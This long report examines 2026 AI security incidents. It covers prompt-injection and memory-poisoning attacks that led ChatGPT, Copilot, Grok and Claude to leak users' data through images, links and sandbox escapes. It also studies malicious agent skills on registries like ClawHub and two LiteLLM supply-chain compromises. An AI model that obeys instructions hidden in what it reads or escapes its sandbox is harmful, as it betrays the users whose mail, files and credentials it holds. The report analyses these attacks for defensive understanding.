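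From then on, every new conversation included the note and went to the attacker's server, even after the user closed the page. This meets the definition of spyware, although the attacker never installed a program on the Mac.

OpenAI could have closed this route for leaking data much earlier. Rehberger reported the image trick in April 2023, and that December OpenAI added a check on image addresses. But the check ran in the app rather than on OpenAI's servers, and only the web version had it. The iPhone app remained vulnerable, and OpenAI then released its Mac and Android apps with the same gap. A September 2024 update to the Mac app blocked the image trick but didn't stop web pages from writing false memories, so Embrace The Red advised users to review their stored memories regularly and delete any they didn't recognise.

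Assistants' memory could still be attacked two years later. In January 2026, The Hacker News (2026) described ZombieAgent, an attack that could plant lasting instructions in ChatGPT's memory. In August, the security company Varonis combined a malicious link with poisoned memory in an attack on Microsoft's Copilot, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. Microsoft patched the flaw on its servers.

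### New ways out in 2026

Varonis also found SearchLeak, an attack it made public in June 2026, in which the outsider's text was in a link. Taler (2026) explains in *SearchLeak* that the search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot accepted a query as part of its web address and treated it as an instruction, so clicking the link had the same effect as typing the attacker's request. Copilot then searched the victim's mail and put what it found into an image. Microsoft disarmed images in Copilot's answers only once an answer was complete, by which time the browser had already loaded the image. The image address pointed to Bing, an approved site, whose image search fetched the attacker's address and so delivered the data.

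Varonis's Reprompt attack had used the same kind of link in January against the personal version of Copilot. Taler writes that the researchers were surprised that it also worked in the enterprise version, which supposedly had stronger protection. The same problem occurred with OpenAI's image check, where a fix for one product didn't reach related products.

The team that found EchoLeak, now at Cato Networks, demonstrated three more zero-click attacks on Copilot in December. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak, and this time the team used AI agents to write and test the malicious prompts. Microsoft's injection filter again failed to stop the attacks. Copilot refused blunt orders but followed instructions that looked like legitimate requests, according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*. One attack sent data out through an image and Bing, weeks after Microsoft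 had fixed SearchLeak. Another made Copilot write a link into a new document, which Microsoft's background systems later opened, even if the user had ended the chat. The third ran a short program in Copilot's code sandbox and sent the data directly to an outside server, although Microsoft's documentation described the sandbox as cut off from the network.

Copilot's sandbox had already failed once that year, in an attack called ChatMate demonstrated by the security company Rubrik. The attack began when a user uploaded an ordinary-looking document. Hidden instructions in it got Copilot's code out of the sandbox and onto the underlying machine, which, unlike the sandbox, had an internet connection. According to HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開*, a Japanese news report, the attacker could then type requests to the victim's Copilot, such as one for every document containing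 passwords, and read the answers. The victim saw only a harmless reply about the uploaded file.

An attack on Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, used encryption to get malicious instructions past filters. The attacker put the encrypted instructions on a web page together with the key. A filter scanning the page would find only scrambled text, but Grok could decrypt it while summarising the page. Following the instructions, Grok then built a false "key" out of the user's personal data and sent it to the attacker, according to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026). Adversa AI, which found the attack, reports in *Grok chat history leak* (2026) that it leaked full chat histories.

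Some vendors prevent an assistant from opening web addresses it has made up. Anthropic's Claude could open only addresses typed by the user, returned by a search, or found on a page it had already fetched. Willison recounts in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that Ayush Paul exploited the last category in July. Paul's site had a link for each letter of the alphabet, and he persuaded Claude to spell out the user's name by following the matching links in order. He also got the user's city and employer. Anthropic responded by stopping Claude from following links on pages it had fetched. ZombieAgent used a similar trick against ChatGPT.

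| Attack | What the user did | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| ChatMate (Copilot) | Uploaded a document | Told in February 2026, fixed in April |
| SearchLeak (Copilot) | Clicked on a link | Fixed by mid-June 2026 |
| Letter-by-letter links (Claude) | Had Claude read a web page | Fixed by mid-July 2026 |
| Encrypted instructions (Grok) | Asked for a summary of a web page | Told in June 2026, still leaking when reported in August |
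| ReLeak (Copilot) | Asked an ordinary question | Told between 29 July and 20 August 2026, fixed between 17 September and 15 November |

Lists of approved sites repeatedly failed to stop leaks because a trusted site can pass on what it receives. Teams and Bing both forwarded data to strangers. In January, another group of researchers got files out of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, by having it upload them to the attacker's account on Anthropic's own servers.

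OpenAI responded with Lockdown Mode, which became available in June 2026. It limits the network requests that ChatGPT can make, using fixed rules that no prompt can override, but OpenAI says it doesn't keep malicious text from reaching the model. Willison welcomed it, but pointed out that its existence implies weaker protection in the default settings. OpenAI's head of security said it wasn't meant for everyone, since it removes useful functions.

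Anthropic relies more on the model. In Claude Code's auto mode, software decides whether each of the agent's actions may go ahead, so the user no longer has to approve them. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks succeeded against three recent Claude models. This is a good result, but the attacks covered only 72 different scenarios. If the 720 attempts were independent, a true success rate of up to about 0.4 per cent would still fit the result. If repeated tries at one scenario add little information, the limit is nearer 4 per cent. A fixed set of scenarios also doesn't show how auto mode would handle an attacker who changes his approach after each failure. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and doubts that auto mode would catch a project whose documentation tells the agent to install a malicious helper package. Qu and colleagues had some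 success with a similar approach in their poisoned skills, though against older models.

### Why vendors and finders disagree on severity

Companies usually score a flaw from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a formula based on set questions, such as whether the attacker needs a password. Microsoft gave SearchLeak 6.5 and the US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). Microsoft scored it lower because the victim had to click on something, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026). Changing that one answer can turn a 6.5 into a 7.5, so the two assessments may otherwise be the same. Microsoft also rated the flaw "critical" on a separate scale of its own, although 6.5 counts as medium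 under the common system.

Researchers and vendors also disagree about whether fooling a model counts as exploiting a security flaw. When Rehberger first reported false memories, in May 2024, OpenAI classed the problem as a model safety issue and closed the ticket. A month later he showed that an attacker could use the memories to send data out. OpenAI blocked that route in September, but web pages could still plant false memories. In November 2025 Google dismissed a report of a similar leak in Antigravity, its coding program, as intended behaviour, although its website listed such leaks as known issues that Google was working on. Microsoft, however, paid Rubrik $48,000 for ChatMate and scored the underlying flaw 8.8. ChatMate relied on a sandbox escape, a type of flaw that security teams have recognised for decades. That may explain some of the difference, since a vendor can repair a sandbox,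 but nobody knows how to stop a model from following instructions in the text it reads.

Researchers and vendors also have money at stake. Ravia's report ends by recommending Aim's own product, and a vendor that declares a report out of scope or already known doesn't have to pay for it. Anthropic gave Paul no reward, saying it had already found the hole.

### What a demonstration proves

A demonstration proves that an attack can work, but seldom shows how often it does. Models can respond differently to the same prompt, and neither Ravia nor Taler gives a success rate, though the experiments on poisoned skills do. Researchers can also demonstrate a much smaller loss than the one they warn about. Taler lists salaries and acquisition plans among the data SearchLeak could expose, but the prompt he published took the title of one email. That is enough to steal a login code, which many services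 put in the subject line, but copying a company's files would take much more work.

Nobody has reported a victim of SearchLeak or ReLeak either. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*, a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, found no reports of active use of SearchLeak. Cato told Infosecurity Magazine, in *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, that it knew of no affected customers. The lack of reports is weaker evidence that nobody was attacked than it would be for an ordinary break-in, because the victim sees a normal answer, the traffic goes to Microsoft's own addresses, and the vendor holds most of the records that would reveal a theft.

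Researchers have published demonstrations for years, but few victims are known, which suggests that criminals haven't relied much on manipulating assistants into leaking data. They may not need to, because a thief with a stolen key can read prompts at an AI gateway, and a malicious browser extension can copy chats from the screen. Both methods work reliably without manipulating a model.

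## Counts of malicious packages and skills in public registries

Published estimates of the share of agent skills that are dangerous range from 0.16 per cent to 37 per cent, although they all come from a few registries between December 2025 and February 2026. The registries differed, but much of the spread comes from what each study counted.

### Vulnerable skills and malicious skills

A vulnerable skill has a weakness that someone other than its author could exploit. Suppose Dana's expenses skill installs the newest version of a PDF package every time it runs. The skill's author means no harm, but an attacker who takes over that package can get onto Dana's laptop. The author of a vulnerable skill can repair it, but a malicious skill's author is the attacker, so a registry has to remove the skill.

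For *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues collected 42,447 skills in December 2025 from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two sites that list skills from public code repositories. After dropping duplicates, very short skills, skills not in English and those whose repositories had disappeared, they had 31,132. They searched these for 14 patterns, such as hidden instructions, and had a language model judge the matches. They classed 8,126 skills, or 26.1 per cent, as vulnerable. That label covered deliberate malice, careless code and features that could enable harm, because the detector couldn't reliably tell them apart. In a sample of 1,218 skills, the most common pattern was the use of a package with no fixed version.

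The paper also reports that 5.2 per cent of skills contained patterns "strongly suggesting malicious intent". One such pattern was collecting keys from the settings where programs usually store them, though legitimate software also has to read those settings.

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a second study with the same lead author, collected 98,380 skills from the same two sites in January 2026. A scan for suspicious patterns flagged 4,287 of them, or 4.4 per cent, close to the earlier 5.2 per cent. The researchers then ran every flagged skill in a sealed container stocked with fake keys. In 762 cases the skill did something suspicious, such as contacting an address that its documentation didn't mention. Two researchers independently reviewed those cases and confirmed 157 skills as malicious, meaning that they behaved harmfully and the code looked deliberate.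 That is 0.16 per cent of all the skills collected and about one in 27 of those flagged.

The sites' operators removed all 157 skills, which suggests that few were misidentified. The true number of malicious skills is probably higher, though. When the researchers checked 413 of the flagged but unconfirmed skills, 1.9 per cent were attacks the test had missed. If that sample is typical, it adds about 80 malicious skills. Another 93.2 per cent of the sample had triggers that never fired during the 60-second test runs, so the test couldn't show what they would do.

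*Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) cites a comparison of three scanners by Koc and colleagues, who point out that a harmless skill can still be risky if it has too much authority, and that a skill with a high risk score may be legitimate.

### ClawHavoc

At the start of February, 341 of the 2,857 skills on the ClawHub registry (11.9 per cent) were malicious, according to a full audit by the security company Koi (2026). A researcher checked every finding. Koi attributed 335 of the malicious skills to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

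The skills posed as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube tools and connectors for Google Workspace. Their documentation listed a helper program to install first, and the helper was spyware. On a Mac it was Atomic Stealer, which copies saved passwords, browser data, documents and chat logs. The Windows helper could record keystrokes, and it came in a password-protected archive that antivirus programs couldn't scan. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found a fake requirement of this kind in 86.3 per cent of 703 malicious skills collected from ClawHub.

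Other malicious skills spy without a separate program. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes some that intercept every message the user sends to the agent, and one that routes the agent's requests through the attacker's server.

The widely repeated figure of 1,184 malicious skills comes from *ClawHavoc*, a report by Antiy CERT, the emergency response team of a Chinese security company. The figure covers ClawHub's whole history up to 5 February 2026, including skills the registry had already removed. Twelve accounts uploaded all of them, and two of those accounts uploaded 1,067, so the total mostly reflects the activity of two uploaders. ClawHub let anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old publish skills.

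Snyk (2026), another security company, examined 3,984 skills, almost all from ClawHub, in the same week and confirmed only 76 as malicious. It found at least one security flaw in 1,467 skills, though these are described in the headline of its study, ToxicSkills, as "malicious payloads". Some of the flaws are that a skill fetches material from the web, which may be its whole purpose. Snyk rated the flaws in 534 skills as critical.

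Antiy's count of 1,184 and Snyk's count of 76 come from the same registry, so the two companies were probably counting different things. Antiy lists 60 packages from an account called moonshine-100rze as still available on 5 February. Snyk's list of malicious skills still available that day has eight entries, only one of them from that account. One explanation is that Antiy counted every version of a skill as a separate package, whereas Snyk counted each skill once.

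Snyk's count of 76 is also an undercount, according to *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues), Snyk's later account of the same scan, because the scan used a saved copy of the registry while attackers kept uploading. Snyk lists fewer malicious skills than Antiy overall, but it attributes more than 40 to an account called zaycv, for which Antiy found 19.

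The registry's size changed quickly too. By 16 February Koi had found 824 malicious skills, but ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700, so the share had fallen below 8 per cent. *SKILLLITE* (2026) quotes a March statement by the technology company Cisco that ClawHavoc had planted over 800 skills, roughly 20 per cent of the registry. ClawHub had about 4,000 skills in early February, and 800 is a fifth of that, so Cisco may have divided a later count by an earlier total.

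| Study | Skills examined | What it counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 from two listing sites, December 2025 | Any risky pattern | 8,126 | 26.1% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 from the same sites, January 2026 | Harmful behaviour seen in a test and judged deliberate | 157 | 0.16% |
| Koi | 2,857 on ClawHub, about 1 February 2026 | Malicious skills, checked by a researcher | 341 | 11.9% |
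| Snyk | 3,984, mostly from ClawHub, early February 2026 | Any security flaw | 1,467 | 36.8% |
| Snyk | The same 3,984 | Malicious skills, confirmed by hand | 76 | 1.9% |
| Antiy CERT | ClawHub's history to 5 February 2026 | Malicious packages | 1,184 | Not given |

These findings led ClawHub to screen skills automatically. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the registry between February and May and found five malicious skills that the screening had not blocked. Three delivered password-stealing software, one of them from a file padded to 22 megabytes so that scanners would skip it. The other two used the agent for financial schemes, such as steering users to products that earned the skill's publisher a commission. Screening probably helped, but Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so its count can't be compared with Koi's 341. All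 four companies sell protection against the threat they measured.

### Why most alarms can be false

When nearly all the skills in a registry are harmless, most of a scanner's alarms can be false even if it rarely makes mistakes. At about the rate that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed, a registry of 100,000 skills would contain 160 malicious ones. A scanner that catches 95 per cent of malicious skills and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones would catch 152 of the 160 and raise 998 false alarms on the other 99,840. Only 152 of its 1,150 alarms, or 13 per cent, would be correct.

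The same scanner looks much better when a larger share of the registry's skills is malicious. This table changes only that share, using rates from three of the studies.

| Malicious share | Malicious skills caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% (Liu, Chen and colleagues) | 152 | 998 | 13% |
| 1.9% (Snyk) | 1,805 | 981 | 65% |
| 11.9% (Koi) | 11,305 | 881 | 93% |

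The pattern scan in the January study did worse than this imaginary scanner. If every skill the researchers didn't confirm as malicious was harmless, the scan wrongly flagged about 4.2 per cent of harmless skills, and only 3.7 per cent of the skills it flagged were malicious. Liu, Chen and colleagues report 99.6 per cent precision (the share of flagged skills that are malicious) for their full process, but they measured it on a test set in which half the skills were malicious. Precision would be lower in a registry where one skill in 600 is malicious, unless people review the flagged skills, as they did in the study.

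Snyk says its detectors for critical flaws raised no false alarms on the 100 most popular skills from a different registry, skills.sh. With a sample that small, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3 per cent, which on ClawHub would mean nearly 120 harmless skills with a critical rating. Popular skills are also likely to be tidier than the average upload. Snyk's claim that the detectors catch 90 to 100 per cent of malicious skills is even weaker, because it found its confirmed cases by reviewing what its own scanner had flagged, so skills the scanner missed had little chance of entering the test.

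### Packages and model files

For ordinary software packages, the available totals come from security vendors and are not given as a share of all packages. Kaspersky detected 19,484 malicious open-source packages in 2025, up 37 per cent from 14,197 in 2024, according to Business Standard. The article does not describe Kaspersky's method or define "malicious". The rise could reflect more attacks, better detection, or one attacker publishing the same code under thousands of names.

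*Software Supply Chain Threat Landscape 2026* (Malik, 2026), from the backup and security software vendor Rubrik, counts incidents instead of packages. It covers 461 incidents reported between 1 January and 28 July. One incident might be a single fake package or a campaign that altered thousands of code repositories. Of the 311 incidents for which Malik could identify the registry, npm accounted for 156 and PyPI for 7.1 per cent. AI featured in 85 of the 461 incidents, sometimes as the target and sometimes as the attacker's tool. The report describes a peak in May, but its monthly figures add up to only 228 incidents, so the trend may not hold for the full set.

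There is less evidence on model files. Malik's report groups Hugging Face with ClawHub and browser and code-editor extension stores in an "other" category, so it gives no separate rate for models. It mentions one malicious Hugging Face repository that reached 244,000 downloads before anyone intervened. Any count of dangerous model files would also be subject to the base-rate problem, since a cautious scanner will flag some harmless pickle files.

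### From a listing to a victim

How far a malicious release spreads depends partly on how quickly people install it. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, reported in 2026 that 50 per cent of organisations install new versions within a day. It also found that 71 per cent leave build components unpinned, meaning that their release pipelines accept whatever version the publisher currently offers. Both habits can bring in a malicious release before a registry removes it. These percentages only measure exposure, since an organisation can have both habits for years without installing anything malicious.

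Download counts come closer to measuring installations. The 60 packages that Antiy CERT found still online had 14,285 downloads in total, an average of about 240 each. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that publishers can inflate these numbers, and security companies download malicious skills to study them. Even a genuine download of a ClawHavoc skill did nothing until the user or the agent followed the instructions and ran the helper.

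Totals also count a package that fooled one person the same as one that reached thousands. Liu, Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which 74.8 per cent of malicious PyPI packages reached end users, but that figure doesn't measure how many people each package affected.

There is some evidence of actual infections. Malik reports that Atomic Stealer turned up in backups from Rubrik customers in retail, government and technology between April and July 2026, and says it spread mainly through ClawHub skills. He doesn't say how many customers had it. The link to skills is also uncertain, because criminals can rent Atomic Stealer on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month, according to Koi, and could have delivered it some other way. Financial losses are even harder to trace. Malik found verified losses in only four incidents, totalling a little over $16.8 million, and most organisations never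 disclose what a breach cost them.

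## The two LiteLLM compromises of 2026

Attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, an AI gateway, in March 2026 and again in October. Both times, they took over accounts that could publish new versions, so they didn't need a flaw in the gateway's own code. Users installed the malicious versions as ordinary updates.

A gateway is a good target because it holds an organisation's provider keys and often runs beside its cloud credentials. LiteLLM is also popular, with more than 95 million monthly downloads in March, according to ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*. Its makers tightened their release process after the first attack, and publicly explained how the attacker had got past it after the second.

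### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

The March attack started with Trivy, a program from Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws. Many projects run Trivy inside their release pipelines, where it can often reach the credentials the pipeline uses. Trivy's code is on GitHub, which hosts code and runs automated jobs on it. According to the threat intelligence company SOCRadar, an attacker exploited a mistake in the settings of Trivy's jobs in late February and stole a token with broad permissions over the project. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March, but not all at once, and the attacker kept some of the stolen access.

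On 19 March a group known as TeamPCP used one of Aqua's automated accounts to swap parts of Trivy for malicious code. Projects usually refer to Trivy on GitHub by a version label, or tag, and anyone who controls the repository can move a tag to different code. TeamPCP moved almost all of the tags (76 of 77 according to SOCRadar, 75 of 76 according to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*). A pipeline set to use the same version it had used for months therefore ran a program that copied its credentials. The stolen token stopped working about five hours later, but by then the program could have copied credentials from many other projects.

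LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy as a security check. On 24 March, malicious versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* said the company believed the attack had begun with Trivy, and that the attackers might have taken over a maintainer's PyPI account. BoostSecurity reports that Rami McCarthy, a researcher at the cloud security company Wiz, had also connected LiteLLM's pipeline to Trivy within hours. There was no direct proof of this link at the time, but the circumstantial evidence was good. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports that the malicious versions of Trivy and LiteLLM contained the same code for stealing credentials. A company that used LiteLLM could therefore lose its passwords because of a mistake at Trivy, even if it had never installed Trivy itself.

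Researchers disagree about whether TeamPCP was looking for an AI product. Trend Micro considers LiteLLM collateral damage in a campaign that spread through developers' tools on PyPI, npm and three other platforms. According to ITPro, Kiran Raj of the security company Endor Labs thinks the group deliberately chose programs that run near valuable credentials. Both views imply much the same danger, because attackers who seek credentials will reach AI gateways whether or not they are interested in AI.

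### What the March versions stole

The malicious code in version 1.82.7 was hidden in one of the gateway's program files and ran when another program loaded that file. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python reads every time it starts, so any Python program on a computer with that version set off the theft, even one that had nothing to do with LiteLLM.

The code collected cloud tokens, the keys that administrators use to log in to servers, cryptocurrency wallets, and the settings files in which developers often keep passwords. It encrypted all this and sent it to the attackers. If it ran in a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run an organisation's programs together, it tried to spread to every machine. It could also leave behind a small program that kept checking for more software to install, so removing LiteLLM was not enough to clean a computer.

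A bug in version 1.82.8 exposed the attack. Its startup file launched a second copy of Python, which read the same file and launched a third, and so on until the computer ran out of memory. According to Snyk, this happened to a developer named McMahon, who traced the problem to LiteLLM and published his findings. Without the bug, the malicious version might have stayed on PyPI for much longer.

People who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the gateway, were not affected because the image specified exact package versions and never fetched the malicious ones.

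### Downloads, domains and victims in March

G DATA's *LiteLLM in the crosshairs* (2026) reports that hundreds of thousands of systems may have downloaded the malicious versions in the roughly 40 minutes they were online, which seems too high. LiteLLM gets 95 million downloads a month across all versions, or about 88,000 every 40 minutes. The number of affected systems should be lower still, because a release pipeline may download the package again each time it runs, so one company can account for hundreds of downloads.

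In August the security company Hudson Rock examined a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. CloudSEK, another security company, put the number of exposed organisations at close to 2,500, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*. A company's domain could appear in the archive because the thieves copied files from its computers, or because a supplier's computer held a login for one of its systems. In the second case, the company would need to change the password, but its own computers would not have been infected.

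The numbers of downloads and domains don't measure confirmed victims, meaning organisations that have acknowledged a break-in or found one in their own logs. A company can download a malicious version onto a test machine that holds no useful keys, or change its keys before anyone tries them.

Australian police have since charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*).

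### The first round of repairs

Within three days LiteLLM had deleted or replaced the affected keys, including those for PyPI, GitHub and Docker, according to LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates*. It removed about 6,000 open branches, which are parallel copies of the code, because an attacker can sometimes use a forgotten branch to run a job with the project's credentials. It also locked the GitHub tools in its pipeline to exact versions, so that moving a tag could no longer change them. It stopped all releases and hired Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, to confirm the source of the attack and check the code.

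Releases resumed with version 1.83.0, from a rebuilt pipeline that kept the stages of a release separate. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* describes several more safeguards that were in place by October. Releases went through a private repository, and PyPI accepted uploads from the project's registered pipeline, so the project no longer had to store a publishing password. LiteLLM signed its Docker images and made their tags unchangeable. Publishing also required an account that worked only on one laptop in the office.

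These were sensible responses to the March attack. Someone who copied a password from the pipeline, as TeamPCP apparently had, would now find it much harder to publish anything.

### Flaws in the gateway itself

The company also had to repair the gateway's code. It hired the security company Veria Labs to audit it and began paying outside researchers who reported flaws. Veria Labs and the researchers found many flaws, including several that would have given an attacker much of what the malicious releases stole.

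| Flaw | What an attacker needed | First stable version with the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in bypass (CVE-2026-35030) | A gateway with an optional sign-in method switched on | 1.83.0 |
| Database flaw (CVE-2026-42208) | A connection to the gateway | 1.83.7 |
| Command flaw in MCP support (CVE-2026-30623) | A valid gateway key | 1.83.7 |
| Obsidian's chain of three flaws | Any ordinary account on the gateway | 1.83.14 |
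| Bypass through a forged web address (CVE-2026-48710) | A gateway that met three particular conditions | 1.84.0 |

The database flaw was in the step where the gateway checks a caller's key by looking it up in a database. An attacker without a real key could send a false one containing database commands, which the database ran during the check. The same database can hold the organisation's keys to its AI providers. LiteLLM fixed the flaw in a stable release before publishing its advisory. Attackers were exploiting it about 36 hours after the advisory became widely available, so an organisation that installs updates once a week could easily have installed the fix too late.

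In June CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, listed another LiteLLM flaw as one attackers were already exploiting. The same month the security company Obsidian published an attack chain, rated 9.9 out of 10 for severity, that let an ordinary user of a gateway become its administrator and run any program on the server. Companies that had installed versions 1.83.7 to 1.83.13 to fix an earlier flaw were still vulnerable to the chain, according to Daily Security Review's *Obsidian Finds CVSS 9.9 Attack Chain in LiteLLM AI Gateway*. Even 1.83.0, the clean version that LiteLLM issued after the March attack, contained the database flaw.

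Users had good reason to install each new version quickly, but the March attack had spread through such quick updates.

Updates also don't help if someone steals a valid key. "LLM Heist", a post published in August, examined what a stolen administrator key, or master key, allows on a fully patched gateway. The key opens the administration pages and authorises changes, and on some installations it also encrypts the provider credentials in the database, according to LiteLLM's *Rotating the Master Key*. Where it does, the key is hard to replace, because a mistake can leave the gateway unable to read its stored credentials, and people tend to put off that kind of job.

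### A key published in May

On 26 May, LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, and chief technology officer, Jaffer, announced a round of security fixes in *May Townhall Updates* and described the LiteLLM Agent Platform as the company's biggest bet yet. The platform, which LiteLLM used internally, is a separate program for running AI agents and has its own master key.

The next day someone at LiteLLM published a settings file containing that key in a public GitHub repository. The company noticed quickly, overwrote the file and marked the keys in it for revocation, but it never revoked the master key, as it admitted in its root-cause analysis of 23 October. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) describes that analysis in detail. Revoking the key was necessary because someone might already have copied the file, and GitHub can keep the old version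 of an overwritten file available to people who know its address.

The key still worked 136 days later, on 10 October, when an unidentified attacker used it to enter the Agent Platform and found a GitHub token there. LiteLLM had given the platform this token so that its agents could propose changes to code. The token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried the owner's full powers over every repository. A separate account for the agents, with narrow permissions, would have been enough.

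The attacker then created temporary branches in two repositories and used them to run jobs that sent him the GitHub tokens of two more engineers. He deleted the records of those jobs minutes later. LiteLLM had removed its old branches in March to prevent this sort of attack, but someone with owner permissions can create new ones.

### The malicious release

The attacker returned on 21 October. He now held tokens for three engineers' accounts, and he used one to change the release pipeline, another to approve the release and the third to delete the records afterwards. He also had a repository called Berri-AI/litellm, a name that differs from the real BerriAI/litellm by one hyphen.

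| Time on 21 October (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker overrides the rules that protect the code and makes the pipeline build from the lookalike repository |
| 11:39 | The pipeline uploads version 1.107.0 to PyPI |
| 11:46 | The pipeline publishes the Docker images |
| 11:53 | The attacker starts deleting the records of the release |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reports the attack |
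| 13:23 | PyPI blocks the version |
| 14:20 | The malicious Docker images are no longer available under the usual tags |

The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* gives 13:20 for the block, a time that comes from Wiz.

A release normally needed approval from the account on the office laptop. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to release bug fixes more often, so any two engineers could now start and approve a release between them. The new rule protected against one dishonest or careless engineer, but not against an outsider who held two engineers' tokens.

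The attacker had the tokens for 11 days before he used them for a release, and the approval rule changed during that time. He may have been waiting for an opening, or the timing may be a coincidence. It's also uncertain how much the old rule would have helped, because he had already used an owner's powers to override one set of protections and might have been able to change the rule as well.

The pipeline signed the malicious images just as it signed genuine ones. The official source code for version 1.107.0 on GitHub was clean, so reviewing it would not have exposed the compromise. The build records listed the lookalike repository as the source, but a reader would have had to notice the hyphen in its name.

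The March compromise did not affect Docker users, but the October one did. Besides its numbered images, LiteLLM publishes general tags, such as "latest", which move to each new release. These tags served the malicious version for about two and a half hours. Customers who used LiteLLM's private enterprise release were not affected.

### LiteLLM's corrections to its first report

LiteLLM's first report, written on the day of the attack, gave a different explanation. The company had found an unfamiliar user account on an internal copy of its gateway that was open to the internet. It suspected that the attacker had got in through a recently patched flaw and found the engineers' tokens in the logs. LiteLLM said that Anthropic's Claude Code sometimes included a user's GitHub token in a response, so a gateway that logged the response would also store the token.

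The first explanation was plausible because LiteLLM had disclosed a fault in March that could write callers' keys into its gateway's logs. Help Net Security and IT-Administrator reported the explanation while the investigation was under way. Two days later, LiteLLM replaced it with the account of the unrevoked key and added a notice to the first report saying that some of the report's assumptions had been inaccurate or incomplete.

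The difference affects what other organisations should learn from the attack. The first version suggests they should update their gateways and stop logging responses. Both steps are reasonable, but neither would have stopped someone with a valid master key and access to an owner's token.

### What version 1.107.0 took

The new malware also ran whenever Python started. It looked for logins to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, for server keys, and for the files that keep a user signed in to coding assistants such as Codex, Claude and Cursor. It tried to read the provider keys in a gateway's database too. Socket, a security company that analysed the code, cautions that the code shows what the attackers wanted but doesn't prove they got it from any particular gateway.

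The malware also collected saved browser passwords, browsing history and the commands a user had typed. The browsing and command histories show what a person has been reading and doing, so this release was closer to ordinary spyware than malware that takes only keys. A second part of the malware regularly checked a file on GitHub for the address of more code to run. The file was empty when Socket looked on 21 October, but the attacker could have filled it later.

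Wiz reported about 49,000 downloads of the malicious version from PyPI. LiteLLM had about 23 million downloads a week, according to Socket, which works out to roughly 237,000 during the 104 minutes that the malicious version was online. If that day was typical, only about a fifth of downloads were of the malicious version. The rest were probably for projects set to install a specific older version. The 49,000 figure comes from ClickPy, a service that tracks PyPI downloads, so it excludes Docker images. Like the March figure, it counts downloads, not computers or companies.

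There is better evidence this time that the stolen credentials were used. About four and a half hours after the theft, Wiz saw the attacker testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Criminals use such access to run AI services at the victim's expense, or sell it to others. In a few cases the attacker also listed the users and access keys in a victim's account, which is often preparation for a deeper break-in. Wiz's observations show that the attacker took working credentials from some organisations, but Martin reported on 26 October that none had publicly confirmed a breach.

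LiteLLM told everyone who had installed the version on an internet-connected computer to assume their credentials were stolen and to change every password and key the computer could reach.

### Why the March repairs failed

On 30 October LiteLLM published "What we are changing after October 21", in which its security director, chief executive and chief technology officer address why the hardening after March did not prevent the second attack. The sequence of events in the root-cause analysis already explains much of that failure.

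Most of the March repairs protected the path from finished code to PyPI. The October attacker came in through an internal tool that wasn't on that path but held an owner's token, which could be used to rewrite the pipeline's instructions. The registered pipeline then uploaded the attacker's code as it would any other. The office laptop was the safeguard that depended least on GitHub, but LiteLLM had relaxed it.

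The company replaced its keys thoroughly during the March emergency, but it did not finish replacing them after the smaller leak in May. Aqua had made a similar mistake in the spring, when it replaced its credentials but left the attackers with some working access. In both cases, the people responsible knew about the exposure and had begun the right repair.

An outside audit didn't prevent this either. The leaked key was still valid on 8 September, when LiteLLM announced an updated SOC 2 Type 2 report, in which an auditor assesses whether a company's security controls worked over a period of time. Auditors generally test samples of a company's controls, so they can easily miss one forgotten key.

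### Changes since October

After the attack, LiteLLM began revoking every token for its internal systems and outside services, and on 23 October it replaced the key that signs its Docker images. On 15 November, starting with the test version 1.111.0-dev.3, it stopped using a stored signing key and switched to keyless signing. The pipeline now proves its identity to an outside service each time it signs and receives a certificate that expires within minutes. This leaves no long-lived signing key to steal, although an attacker who hijacks the pipeline can still request a certificate.

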